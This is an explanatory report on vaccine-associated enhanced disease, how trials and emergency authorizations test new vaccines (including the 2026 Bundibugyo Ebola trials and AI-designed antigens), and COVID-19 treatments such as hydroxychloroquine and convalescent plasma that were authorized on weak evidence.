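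In antibody-dependent enhancement (ADE), antibodies that bind to a virus without disabling it help it enter cells. An antibody is shaped like a Y. Its arms hold the virus, while its stem fits Fc receptors on some immune cells, which use them to swallow whatever antibodies have coated. If the virus still works, it can then multiply inside the cell. A high level of an antibody may neutralise a virus that a lower level of the same antibody helps.

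Immune complexes, which are clumps of antibody and virus, can also make a later infection worse. In the lungs, they can settle around the small airways and activate complement, a group of blood proteins that promote inflammation. FDA's *Considerations for Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Vaccine Safety in Pediatric Populations* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a killed RSV vaccine to normal mice and to mice lacking a key complement protein, then infected both groups. The inflammation looked similar under the microscope, but the airways of the normal mice were much more prone to tighten.

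T cells can also respond in the wrong way. Helper T cells release signals that direct other immune cells. Their Th1 response helps to kill infected cells and works well against most viruses. Their Th2 response works well against parasitic worms and also drives allergies. In a lung infected with a virus, a Th2 response produces mucus and attracts inflammatory cells called eosinophils, but does little to clear the infection. Th1 cells can contribute to the damage too. Dillard and colleagues cite a study in which the blocked airways and weight loss depended on them.

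### Two killed vaccines from the 1960s

Between 1965 and 1967, US investigators tested a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in children. It was made by killing the virus with formalin, a formaldehyde solution. The children tolerated it well and made antibodies, but then RSV spread through their communities. In the best-known group, 80% of the vaccinated children who caught the virus needed hospital treatment, compared with 5% of infected controls. Two vaccinated children died, aged 14 and 16 months. *Respiratory syncytial virus*, a review of the disease, reports that in another trial 69% of vaccinated children developed pneumonia, compared with 9% of controls.

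Differences this large cannot be due to chance. The two deaths are harder to interpret, because RSV can kill unvaccinated infants and both children also had bacteria in their lungs. Their tissue, when examined later, showed signs of complement activation around the airways. Only children under two who had never had RSV developed enhanced disease, and none developed it twice, so an earlier natural infection seems to protect against it.

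Before the trials, researchers gave the vaccine to animals but did not then infect them. When later researchers infected vaccinated animals, several species developed enhanced disease. Dillard and colleagues conclude that the same experiments would have revealed the danger if done before the trials. They are probably right, although the later researchers knew what to look for.

A killed measles vaccine caused a similar problem after it was on the US market. Children received it from 1963 to 1967, and some who later caught measles developed a high fever, inflamed lungs and an unusual rash. *Identify-Isolate-Inform*, a guide for emergency doctors, notes that the rash could start on the hands and feet, and that doctors often mistook the illness for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks. This "atypical measles" affected up to 60% of the children who received the vaccine.

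The RSV trials made developers very cautious about vaccinating infants against the virus. The United States did not license an RSV vaccine until 2023, and then only for older adults and for pregnant women, who pass antibodies to their babies.

### Dengvaxia

Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease caused by four types of virus. Infection with one type protects against that type, but a second infection with another type is more likely to be severe. Antibody-dependent enhancement (ADE) is a common explanation, though researchers disagree about how much it contributes. Dengvaxia, a live vaccine from the French company Sanofi, carries genes from all four types. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection can carry the higher risk of a second one.

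Sanofi's two largest trials of its dengue vaccine enrolled more than 31,000 children in Asia and Latin America, and two-thirds of them received the vaccine. It reduced dengue overall during the first 25 months. But with longer follow-up, more of the vaccinated children aged two to five went to hospital with dengue than investigators expected based on the placebo group.

Young children are less likely to have had dengue, so either their age or their lack of earlier infection could have explained this. The investigators had little data to separate the two. They knew whether earlier infection had occurred in only about 2,000 vaccinated children in each trial, according to *Dengue Vaccine*, the 2021 recommendations of US vaccine advisers.

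There was also a hint of harm in older children. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* reports that in the fourth year of the Asian trial, 12 vaccinated children aged 9 to 11 were hospitalized with dengue, compared with three in the placebo group. Twice as many children had received the vaccine as the placebo, so about ten of the 15 cases would be expected in the vaccinated group even if the vaccine had no effect. Chance alone would produce 12 or more cases in that group about one time in five.

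The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren against dengue in 2016 and reached about 830,000 of them. In November 2017, Sanofi announced a reanalysis that used stored blood samples to estimate who had had dengue before vaccination. Among children aged 9 to 16 who had not had dengue, the vaccine increased hospitalisation for the disease by 44% over five years and more than doubled severe dengue. It reduced hospitalisation by 80% among those who had already had it.

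The harm was hard to see because most children in the affected countries had already had dengue. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that 15% of the vaccinated Filipino children had not had it. The table applies the trial results to such a population, setting the risk for an unvaccinated child with no earlier infection at 1.

| Children | Risk of hospitalisation without vaccine | Risk with vaccine |
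|---|---|---|
| Never had dengue (15%) | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Had dengue before (85%) | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| All children | 1.61 | 0.51 |

Vaccination would reduce hospitalisations by about two-thirds overall but put roughly 125,000 children at higher risk. It would increase the total only if more than three-quarters of the children had never had dengue. On these figures, Dengvaxia would prevent about 18 hospitalisations for each one it caused. Doctors could have kept most of this benefit and avoided much of the harm by first testing children's blood for signs of a past dengue infection. The US advisers later recommended the vaccine only for children with laboratory evidence of an earlier infection.

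### The infant RSV trial of 2024

By the 2020s, developers could make the RSV fusion protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell, and they had a list of warning signs of enhanced disease to check for. Moderna tested two mRNA vaccines based on this version of the protein, one of which also included a protein from a related virus. Vaccinated mice and cotton rats showed none of these signs when researchers later infected them.

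The company then tested the RSV vaccine in adults and in older children who had already had the virus. Next, it gave both vaccines to children aged 8 to 23 months and followed them through a full RSV season. The safety board saw no sign of enhanced disease and let the trial move on to infants aged 5 to 7 months.

The protocol required a pause if two participants developed severe RSV illness. This happened in July 2024, and Moderna stopped giving doses. By the autumn, five of the 40 infants on the lower dose had become severely ill or gone to hospital, compared with one of 20 on placebo. One vaccinated infant needed a ventilator. All six recovered.

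Taken alone, this imbalance is weak evidence of harm. If the vaccines had no effect on which six of the 60 infants fell seriously ill, at least five of the six would be in the vaccinated groups about one time in three. Two of the five seriously ill vaccinated infants also had COVID-19 at the time. But investigators had good reason to take the imbalance seriously because of the 1960s trials, and the vaccines had clearly not prevented severe illness.

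FDA put a hold on enrolling children under two in US trials of any RSV vaccine, and extended the hold to children aged two to five who had never had the virus. Moderna ended its programme for children under two who had not been infected. Healio's *FDA committee asks for more data on RSV vaccine safety in infants* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the agency's outside advisers asked for more data. FDA told them that the cause and mechanism "have not been established".

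One possible explanation is that the infants caught the virus before they had enough antibody to block it. Four of the five had received two of their three planned doses, and the other had received one. *Sub-neutralizing levels of antibodies against RSV F protein enhance RSV infection* reports laboratory evidence that too little antibody can help the virus enter cells through Fc receptors. We don't know whether this happened in the infants. Their blood samples contained high levels of neutralising antibody, but staff took the samples after the infections, which would have raised those levels.

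Moderna has continued to study the RSV vaccine in older children. *Safety and Immunogenicity of an mRNA Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccine, mRNA-1345* (Moore, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a single dose at ages 2 to 17 and notes that there is still no RSV vaccine for children.

### How developers tested the COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists worried about enhanced disease from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some experimental vaccines against the related SARS and MERS viruses had caused eosinophils to build up in the lungs of infected mice, and a vaccine against a cat coronavirus had made infected cats sicker. Gartlan and colleagues criticise some of this evidence for its poor-quality tissue studies and inconsistent definitions of enhanced disease. Still, regulators required developers to address the risk, according to *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

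Developers vaccinated animals, infected them and examined their lungs for unusual damage. The Oxford vaccine's developers examined monkeys using both CT scans and tissue samples, and found no enhanced disease. Their paper, *ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 protection against SARS-CoV-2 in rhesus macaque and ferret challenge models*, notes that several studies of other COVID-19 vaccines in monkeys had found none either.

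Developers also compared the amount of neutralising antibody with the total amount that bound the spike protein, because a lot of binding with little neutralisation would have been a warning. They measured which signals the T cells released and found mainly Th1 responses. *Advances and gaps in SARS-CoV-2 infection models* reports this for all the vaccines then in emergency use or late trials.

The human trials tested most directly whether the vaccines made later infections worse. In Moderna's main trial, 30 people in the placebo group developed severe COVID-19, compared with none in the vaccine group. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, nine people developed severe disease after placebo and one after the vaccine. These results make it very unlikely that either vaccine was causing widespread enhanced disease at that point.

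They were less informative about what would happen once protection faded. Only 11 vaccinated people in Moderna's trial had caught COVID-19 by then, compared with 185 on placebo. About 16% of the placebo cases were severe, and none of the vaccinated cases were. But even if vaccinated people who caught COVID-19 had the same risk of severe illness as those on placebo, there was about a one-in-seven chance that none of the 11 cases would be severe. The trial therefore showed that vaccination prevented severe illness overall, but provided little evidence about how it affected the severity of the infections that still occurred.

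That evidence came later, when very large numbers of vaccinated people caught the Delta and Omicron variants and were still less likely than unvaccinated people to need hospital treatment. In *Vaccine-associated enhanced disease in humans and animal models*, Bigay, Le Grand and colleagues (2022) conclude that clinical and epidemiological evidence has eased the early concerns.

### Why a trial can miss enhanced disease

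A trial can detect enhanced disease only in volunteers who become infected, and even a large trial may have very few of them. Suppose a vaccine turns one mild infection in ten into a severe one. If ten vaccinated people catch the virus, there is a 35% chance that none of them will show the harm, whether the trial enrolled 1,000 people or 20,000. Investigators would need about 200 infected people in each group to have a good chance of showing that a vaccine doubles the share of infections that become severe, from 10% to 20%.

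Small early trials can detect only very large effects. Moderna planned to enrol about 120 infants in the youngest age group of its RSV vaccine trial. According to the company's report, *Safety and Immunogenicity of an mRNA-Based Rsv Vaccine* (2024), this would give at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe illness from 1% to 20% a year. The trial could easily have missed a doubling in the rate of severe illness.

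A trial that ends after a few months will mostly cover the period soon after vaccination, when antibody levels may be high enough to prevent infection. Those levels can later fall too low to prevent it. The trial also needs volunteers who have never had the infection. Testing an RSV vaccine in adults who have had RSV many times can show whether it causes fever or a sore arm, but shows little about enhanced disease in infants.

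A trial held while one strain is dominant may not predict what will happen with another. Antibodies that neutralise the first strain may bind to the second without neutralising it. Dengvaxia's protection at ages 9 to 16 ranged from 47% against one type of dengue to 83% against another, according to *State of the Art on Vaccine Development Against Dengue Infection*. A trial during an outbreak of only the type it protected against best would have made the vaccine look much better than it was.

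This is a particular problem for broad coronavirus vaccines such as pEVAC-PS. Its first trial found antibody binding without much neutralisation, which is one of the warning signs for enhanced disease but far from evidence of harm. The volunteers had also been vaccinated before, so their response may not resemble that of someone with no immunity. To check for enhanced disease with bat viruses that have not yet infected people, researchers would have to infect vaccinated animals.

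### Whether laboratory markers are good enough

In a pandemic, developers would like to use these laboratory and animal tests to show quickly that a new antigen is safe. The table compares their results with what happened in people.

| Evidence | Killed RSV vaccine, 1960s | mRNA RSV vaccines, 2024 | First COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralising antibodies | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| T-cell response | Strongly Th2 in mice | No Th2 bias in animals | Mainly Th1 |
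| Infection of vaccinated animals | Enhanced disease, found only after the trials | No enhanced disease | No enhanced disease in monkeys |
| Result in people | Far more hospitalisation | More severe cases, possibly by chance | Fewer severe cases |

People who favour relying on the markers can point to the first and last columns. The tests would probably have stopped the killed RSV vaccine, and they correctly cleared the COVID-19 vaccines. The tests also cover several mechanisms, and a dangerous vaccine would have to pass every test to be cleared. Unvaccinated people may also be dying while researchers wait for hundreds of infections among vaccinated volunteers.

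Sceptics can point to the infant trial, in which Moderna's mRNA vaccines had the right antigen, produced strong neutralising antibodies and had passed the animal tests, yet more vaccinated infants became seriously ill. The FDA acknowledges that animal studies cannot reliably predict enhanced disease in infants who have never had RSV, and said in 2024 that no new animal model or technology had significantly improved prediction since 2017. Some developers still hope to reassure regulators with similar animal tests. *Adenovector 26 Encoded RSV Prefusion F Protein (Ad26.RSV.preF)* reports that another vaccine does not predispose rodents to enhanced disease, but Moderna's vaccines had passed rodent tests too.

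The sceptics have the better case when the antigen is new and the recipients have no immunity. Researchers chose the markers by studying a few vaccines that went wrong, mostly killed ones, and an AI-designed antigen could cause harm in a way that none of the markers detects. Bad marker results are a good reason to stop, while good results are enough to start a small trial but not to vaccinate millions of people who have never been exposed to the virus.

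During a large outbreak, collecting the extra evidence might not take long, because many volunteers would soon be exposed. Investigators could also store a blood sample from every volunteer before the first dose. If Sanofi had done this in its dengue trials, it could have directly compared children with and without earlier infections, perhaps before the Philippines began its vaccination campaign.

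## How emergency authorization shortens the tests

In a declared emergency, regulators may let people use a product before its developer has finished testing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this brought vaccines to the public years sooner than usual. Overlapping the development steps and paying for factories early saved most of that time, and the tests themselves were shortened less than many people assume.

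### What the law requires

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before it can receive full approval, meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. Vaccines must by law be "safe, pure, and potent", and FDA expects similar evidence for them. The standard for an emergency use authorization (EUA) is much lower. Once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies such authorizations, FDA can authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe that it "may be effective", its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

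| Route | Evidence of benefit | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| US full approval | Substantial evidence from well-controlled studies | A licence with no end date |
| US emergency use authorization | Reasonable belief that the product "may be effective" | Permission that ends with the emergency declaration, or earlier if FDA revokes it |
| EU conditional marketing authorization | Benefits outweigh risks on incomplete data, and the company can probably supply the rest | A one-year licence, renewable |
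| WHO Emergency Use Listing | Likely benefits outweigh foreseeable risks on the data so far | A temporary listing that countries and UN agencies can rely on |

A company must complete agreed studies to keep the EU's conditional licence. UN agencies use WHO's listing to decide which vaccines to buy, and countries without a large regulator use it to decide whether to allow a vaccine. The listing alone does not put a product on sale in any country.

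The American standard gives the FDA wide discretion. In August 2022, the agency authorized a fifth of the usual dose of an approved mpox vaccine, injected into the skin, mainly because an earlier study had found antibody levels similar to those from the full dose. It had also authorized some COVID-19 treatments on weak evidence and later withdrawn the authorizations.

FDA was much stricter with COVID-19 vaccines, because they were for healthy people. In its June 2020 guidance, it recommended that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. In October, after resistance from the White House, FDA published the further condition that investigators should have followed at least half of the volunteers for at least two months after their last dose.

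FDA set these conditions as policy, and the statute did not require them. Under pressure in another pandemic, FDA could lawfully authorize an AI-designed vaccine based on antibody levels in a few hundred people, if it judged that the vaccine might work and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and hoped to have the first doses ready by January 2021. Normally, a company waits for the results of each trial before it pays for the next stage, because most candidates fail and a vaccine factory can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Under Warp Speed, the government paid several companies to prepare large trials and manufacture doses while the early trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but nobody outside the trials would have received it. Pfizer paid for its own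 development, though it had a $1.95 billion government order that depended on the FDA's permission.

Some of the spending was wasted. Sanofi and GSK had a contract worth up to $2.1 billion, but in December 2020 they postponed their large trial because the vaccine had produced too weak an immune response in older adults. At a Baltimore factory making two other vaccines, workers contaminated enough material for up to 15 million doses of one with ingredients from the other. Quality tests found the problem before any of those doses reached the public.

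The table shows how long each step took for Moderna's vaccine.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, once the virus's sequence was public | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making doses and preparing the first human trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, until the large trial began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, until the application to FDA | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
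| FDA's review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

Design therefore took less than 1% of the time. CEPI, the international vaccine fund that also supports GBP511, puts the design time at 36 hours in *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). Moderna and its NIH partners could work so fast because researchers already knew how to stabilise the spike protein of the related coronavirus that causes MERS. The team finished the design before anyone had solved the structure of the new spike, so the six weeks without that structure, which the National Academies hope AI will eliminate next time, did not delay it.

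Several of the later steps overlapped. Moderna began its phase 2 trial before phase 1 had finished, and its large trial before it had complete results from phase 2. The FDA read parts of the application as they arrived, and its final review took 18 days, compared with about ten months for an ordinary vaccine application. Moderna also ran some of its animal studies alongside the first human trial. This put slightly more risk on the first volunteers, who received the vaccine before researchers knew how vaccinated monkeys would respond to the virus.

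The large trials kept nearly all the features that make a trial's results reliable. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000. Both companies compared the vaccine with a placebo, and an independent board monitored the results. The main change was shorter follow-up. Companies would normally follow participants for at least six months before applying for approval. FDA settled on a median of two months partly because most known vaccine reactions begin within six weeks. By the time FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, investigators had followed about 12,000 recipients for at least six months.

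The trials also finished quickly because so many people were falling ill. Moderna planned its main analysis for when the vaccine and placebo groups together had 151 cases of COVID-19. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo and one in 200 of them falls ill each month. That gives 75 cases a month, so investigators would have about 150 cases after two months even if the vaccine prevented every case in the vaccine group. With a tenth as much illness, they would wait 20 months. Investigators could shorten that wait only by enrolling more people or deliberately infecting volunteers, not by using better software.

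### What the trials lost when the placebo group was vaccinated

After the authorizations in December 2020, Pfizer and Moderna began to tell volunteers what they had received and to offer the vaccine to those on placebo. Many of these volunteers could soon have got it elsewhere anyway. By mid-April 2021, nearly everyone in Moderna's placebo group had taken the vaccine.

Investigators could then no longer directly measure how fast protection faded, or how much the vaccine reduced the severity of infections with later variants. They also lost the fairest way to detect a late increase in common problems such as heart attacks.

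That December, Steven Goodman, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, recommended to the FDA's advisers a compromise called a blinded crossover. All participants return for a second course of injections. Those who had the placebo now get the vaccine, those who had the vaccine get the placebo, and nobody learns which came first. Researchers can then estimate how fast protection fades by comparing people who received the vaccine early with those who received it late. Novavax used this design in its American trial in 2021.

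A crossover protects all the volunteers but does much less to reveal late harms, because within a few months everyone has had the vaccine. If a harm began two years after vaccination, it would appear in one group a few months before the other, and researchers would have only those months to notice a difference.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo gives a more recent measure of how fast testing can go. The outbreak is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola epidemics, and there is still no approved vaccine or treatment for it. The vaccines being tested were not designed by AI, but they must go through the same steps as AI-designed ones.

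| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Confirmed cases in the country, latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency | 8 |
| 24 July | 68 | First volunteer receives ChAdOx1 BDBV | 2,905 |
| 25 August | 100 | Two vaccines in phase 1 trials | 5,514 |
| 23 October | 159 | Efficacy trial begins, with Ervebo | Over 9,700 |
| 30 November | 197 | ChAdOx1 BDBV joins the efficacy trial | Over 12,100 |

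The first count understates the outbreak. In its declaration, reprinted in The Katy News' *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO also listed 246 suspected cases and warned of a potentially much larger outbreak. The July figure comes from The Nation Thailand's *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026) and the August one from ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026).

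ChAdOx1 BDBV, a vaccine from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to deliver the gene for a Bundibugyo surface protein, the same method as the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. IPPS, the secretariat that tracks progress on pandemic countermeasures, reports in *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) that the Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, before anyone had received the vaccine. Moderna's mRNA vaccine followed, with its first dose given in Canada on 3 August.

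Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, was already stockpiled and needed no design work or phase 1 trial. Gavi (2026), the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, announced on 7 August that WHO's advisers had recommended Ervebo for a phase 3 trial. The first volunteer received it 11 weeks later. On day 100, CEPI reported that the protocol was still in development and the partners were planning their submissions to regulators and ethics committees. Lurie and Kelland put CEPI's funding gap at $128 million in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*.

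Better preparation could probably have removed much of that delay. PARTNERS, a trial of an antibody and an antiviral drug for people ill with the virus, enrolled its first patient on 2 July, day 46. According to IPPS, researchers had agreed the core protocol in February 2024 and had already used it in an outbreak of the related Marburg virus, so they only had to add annexes for the new virus and the affected countries. Comparing this with a vaccine trial is a little unfair, because a treatment trial recruits people who are already in hospital, while a vaccine trial has to find healthy people in an area with armed conflict.

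By early December, investigators had not reported whether any of the vaccines protects against Bundibugyo virus. allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins* gives January 2027 as the expected date of initial results. Gavi has already bought 1.5 million doses of ChAdOx1 BDBV in case the results are good. Meg Doherty of WHO says in WUWM's *Ebola vaccine trials begin in DRC* (2026) that she hopes a wider rollout could follow over the next six months or so.

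### Ring vaccination

The efficacy trial, called Tumaini, uses ring vaccination. When a laboratory confirms a case, field teams trace the patient's close contacts, and sometimes the contacts of those contacts, and offer to vaccinate this "ring" of people. Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, so most people in the region will not be exposed during a trial, while several people in one ring may fall ill within weeks. Investigators can therefore learn more from a few thousand contacts than from a much larger random sample.

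WHO and its partners used the method to test Ervebo in Guinea in 2015. They randomly assigned each ring to immediate vaccination or to vaccination after 21 days. They counted only illnesses that began at least ten days after the assignment, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. WUWM's *New Ebola Vaccine Has '100 Percent' Effectiveness In Early Results* (2015) reports no such cases in the immediate group and 16 in the delayed group.

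The 16 cases are strong evidence that the vaccine worked, but weaker than 16 unrelated cases would be, because they came from seven rings and people in the same ring infect one another. If the vaccine had done nothing, each affected ring would have had roughly an even chance of being in either group. The chance of all seven being in the delayed group would be (1/2)^7, or one in 128. Treating the 16 cases as unrelated would give (1/2)^16, or one in 65,536.

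The investigators then stopped delaying vaccination. In the final analysis, there were still no cases among people vaccinated immediately, compared with 23 among those vaccinated late or not at all, according to The Conversation's *The new '100% effective' Ebola vaccine owes a debt to the scientists*. The figure of 23 is less reliable than it looks, because some of the unvaccinated people had refused the vaccine and may have differed from the others in other ways.

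The Guinea design could show quickly whether the vaccine worked, but it was much less useful for assessing safety. The comparison between the groups lasted only three weeks, so it could not reveal a harm that began in the second month.

Tumaini is also adaptive, so investigators can change parts of it under rules set in advance. They can test several vaccines under one protocol and add a new one when its early data are ready. ChAdOx1 BDBV could therefore join five weeks after the start, and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) says that Moderna's vaccine should follow shortly. Investigators in adaptive trials can usually also drop a vaccine that is clearly failing.

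Adding vaccines at different times can produce misleading comparisons. If medical care improves between October and January, people who join later will do better whichever vaccine they receive. Investigators need to compare each vaccine with a group that enrolled during the same weeks.

The vaccines may also differ in what they prevent. WHO's advisers warned that Ervebo might do little to prevent illness from Bundibugyo virus but could still prevent deaths, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*. The trial therefore measures whether Ervebo reduces severe disease and death, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. The Straits Times' *Ebola vaccine trial begins in Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that the trial also includes pregnant women and children aged 12 and over,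 so it should provide evidence about groups that developers often exclude.

Ring vaccination works only if field teams can find contacts. allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports 400 to 500 new cases a week in mid-November and contact follow-up below target. New cases are still appearing among people nobody was monitoring, according to Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026). allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that only four rings were in place in early November.

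The plan is to give ChAdOx1 BDBV to 200 volunteers at first. If none of them has a serious reaction, the risk of such a reaction could still be as high as one in 67, by the rule of three.

### Whether faster design would bring vaccines sooner

CEPI had chosen its first Bundibugyo vaccines for funding by 1 June, day 15. Even if designers had spent all 15 days on the antigen and software had cut that time to zero, ChAdOx1 BDBV would have entered the efficacy trial on day 182 instead of day 197. The real saving would have been smaller, because CEPI also spent part of that time reviewing candidates and consulting WHO and the affected countries. The 129 days between the first volunteer and the efficacy trial were almost two-thirds of the 197 days. Lurie and Kelland also conclude that faster design is not enough if manufacturing, trials and approval don't keep up.

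AI could help more by solving harder design problems and proposing better candidates than by saving a few days. Designers were quick in 2020 and 2026 because others had spent years studying related viruses. If the next pandemic virus comes from a family that nobody has studied, design could take much longer. Researchers have tried for four decades to design an effective HIV vaccine without success, and software that solved a problem like that would save far more than two weeks. A better first candidate would also help a lot, since a failed efficacy trial can waste most of a year, and AI might propose one.

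These benefits are plausible, but they don't justify a shorter trial. Doctors would have less experience with vaccines against an unfamiliar family of viruses, so regulators would have more reason to wait for results in people.

### What evidence could exist by day 100

The 100 Days Mission, which CEPI promotes, aims for safe, effective and accessible countermeasures within 100 days of a pandemic threat. By then, a developer could have good evidence about manufacturing quality, as well as antibody results from animals and perhaps a study of infected animals, but it would have much less evidence from people.

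By day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, only 32 days had passed since the first person received the vaccine ChAdOx1 BDBV. Oxford's phase 1 trial has places for 50 people, 40 of whom receive the vaccine. Staff record unexpected symptoms for 28 days after the injection. Even if all 40 had been vaccinated on the first day and none had a serious reaction, the risk of one could still have been as high as one in 13.

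Antibody levels from those volunteers would not have shown whether the vaccine protects people. When researchers reported on three vaccine schedules in 2022, they did not know what level of antibodies protects against Ebola, according to Popular Science's *Ebola vaccines in African countries successfully produced antibodies in kids and adults*.

A trial of protection would have to begin almost immediately to finish within 100 days. The Guinea trial took three to four months by itself, though it ran when the epidemic was fading, and a trial with more cases could be quicker. FDA's COVID-19 rule leaves even less time, because at least half of the volunteers must be followed for two months after their last dose. Moderna's two doses are 28 days apart, so dosing and follow-up would take about 88 days. At least half of the volunteers would need their first dose by day 12, and FDA would still have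 no time to read the results. With a single-dose vaccine, they would need it by about day 40. IPPS accepts that the quick start against Bundibugyo virus did not mean a new vaccine could be ready for authorization within 100 days.

The 100-day target is more realistic for a small change to a vaccine already shown to work. CEPI gives the example of Moderna's Omicron booster, which took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval. But if a regulator authorized a new AI-designed antigen on day 100, it would probably be relying on animal studies, antibody measurements and trials in at most a few hundred volunteers. The regulator would not know whether the vaccine protected people or made a later infection worse.

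A more useful goal would be to start the efficacy trial by day 100. Governments would need a pre-approved protocol, trained field teams and doses ready. In the Bundibugyo outbreak this would have been tight but possible, because the first volunteers had about a month of follow-up by then. ChAdOx1 BDBV would have entered the efficacy trial 97 days sooner, and people at high risk could have started receiving it while the trial tested whether it worked.

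## COVID-19 treatments authorized on weak evidence

Several of the COVID-19 treatments that FDA authorized for emergency use are no longer in use. The agency's initial check failed for hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, which it authorized before anyone had shown that they worked. Large trials later found no benefit for most patients. The four antibody products in the table did well in placebo-controlled trials but stopped working when the virus changed, so their withdrawal doesn't mean that the initial check failed.

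| Product | Authorized | Evidence from patients at the time | Larger or later trials | Withdrawn or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 28 March 2020 | Small studies without random assignment | No fewer deaths | Revoked June 2020 |
| Convalescent plasma | 23 August 2020 | Two small, inconclusive trials; records of treated patients | No fewer deaths in hospital | Limited to people with weak immune systems, December 2021 |
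| Bamlanivimab | 9 November 2020 | Placebo-controlled trial in over 450 outpatients | Fewer illnesses in nursing homes | Revoked April 2021 |
| Casirivimab–imdevimab | 21 November 2020 | Placebo-controlled trial in about 800 outpatients | Hospitalisation or death: 1.3%, against 4.6% on placebo | Restricted January 2022 |
| Sotrovimab | 26 May 2021 | Early results from 583 outpatients in a placebo-controlled trial | Hospitalisation or death: 1%, against 6% on placebo | Use ended April 2022 |
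| Tixagevimab–cilgavimab (for prevention) | 8 December 2021 | Placebo-controlled trial in about 5,200 people: 0.2% fell ill, against 1.0% on placebo | Longer follow-up gave a similar result | Use ended January 2023 |

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria pill that doctors also prescribe for lupus and arthritis. In early 2020, researchers found that it stopped the coronavirus in cell cultures. In a brief report on 100 patients in China, researchers claimed that people improved on chloroquine, a close relative, but did not specify the comparison group. Researchers in France reported that the amount of virus fell faster in 20 treated patients than in untreated patients, but they had not assigned the treatment at random. The FDA authorized both drugs for hospital patients who could not join a trial.

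When FDA revoked the authorization, it explained a mistake in the laboratory argument. Scientists had measured how much drug the liquid around the cells needed to contain to stop the virus, then compared this with the total amount expected to build up in the lungs. They should have compared it with the amount that stays free in the body's fluids. At the authorized doses, that amount is far too low to stop the virus, and a high enough dose would be toxic. Most of the many published papers that predicted the drug would work relied on the same faulty comparison.

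The drug also had known risks to the heart. By early May, FDA had found 109 reports of serious heart problems in people who took either drug for COVID-19, and 25 of those people had died. Most had also taken another medicine that can disturb the heartbeat. FDA could not calculate a rate, because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs.

On 5 June, investigators in RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. The FDA revoked the authorization ten days later. Later trials supported that decision. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* combines 13 trials with 18,540 patients and reports that the drug had no benefit and that serious adverse events were about a quarter more common with it.

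President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drug, and critics accused FDA of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). Rick Bright had led BARDA, the federal agency that asked for the authorization. He objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that FDA had not inspected. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that the government transferred him to another agency and that he was seeking reinstatement when the authorization ended. FDA says it tested samples of the imports and they met its standards.

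### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. By August 2020, tens of thousands of Americans had received it through a programme led by the Mayo Clinic, outside any randomised trial. Everyone in the programme got plasma, so researchers could only compare patients whose plasma had high antibody levels with patients whose plasma had lower levels. Within seven days, 8.9% of patients in the group with the highest levels had died, compared with 13.7% in the group with the lowest.

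The difference is 4.8 percentage points, which is 35% of 13.7%. At a White House briefing on 23 August, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn used the 35% to claim that of 100 people sick with COVID-19, "35 would have been saved". Even if the strong plasma caused the whole difference, it would have saved fewer than five more people per hundred than the weak plasma. Hahn apologised the next day and said he should have described the 35% as a relative reduction.

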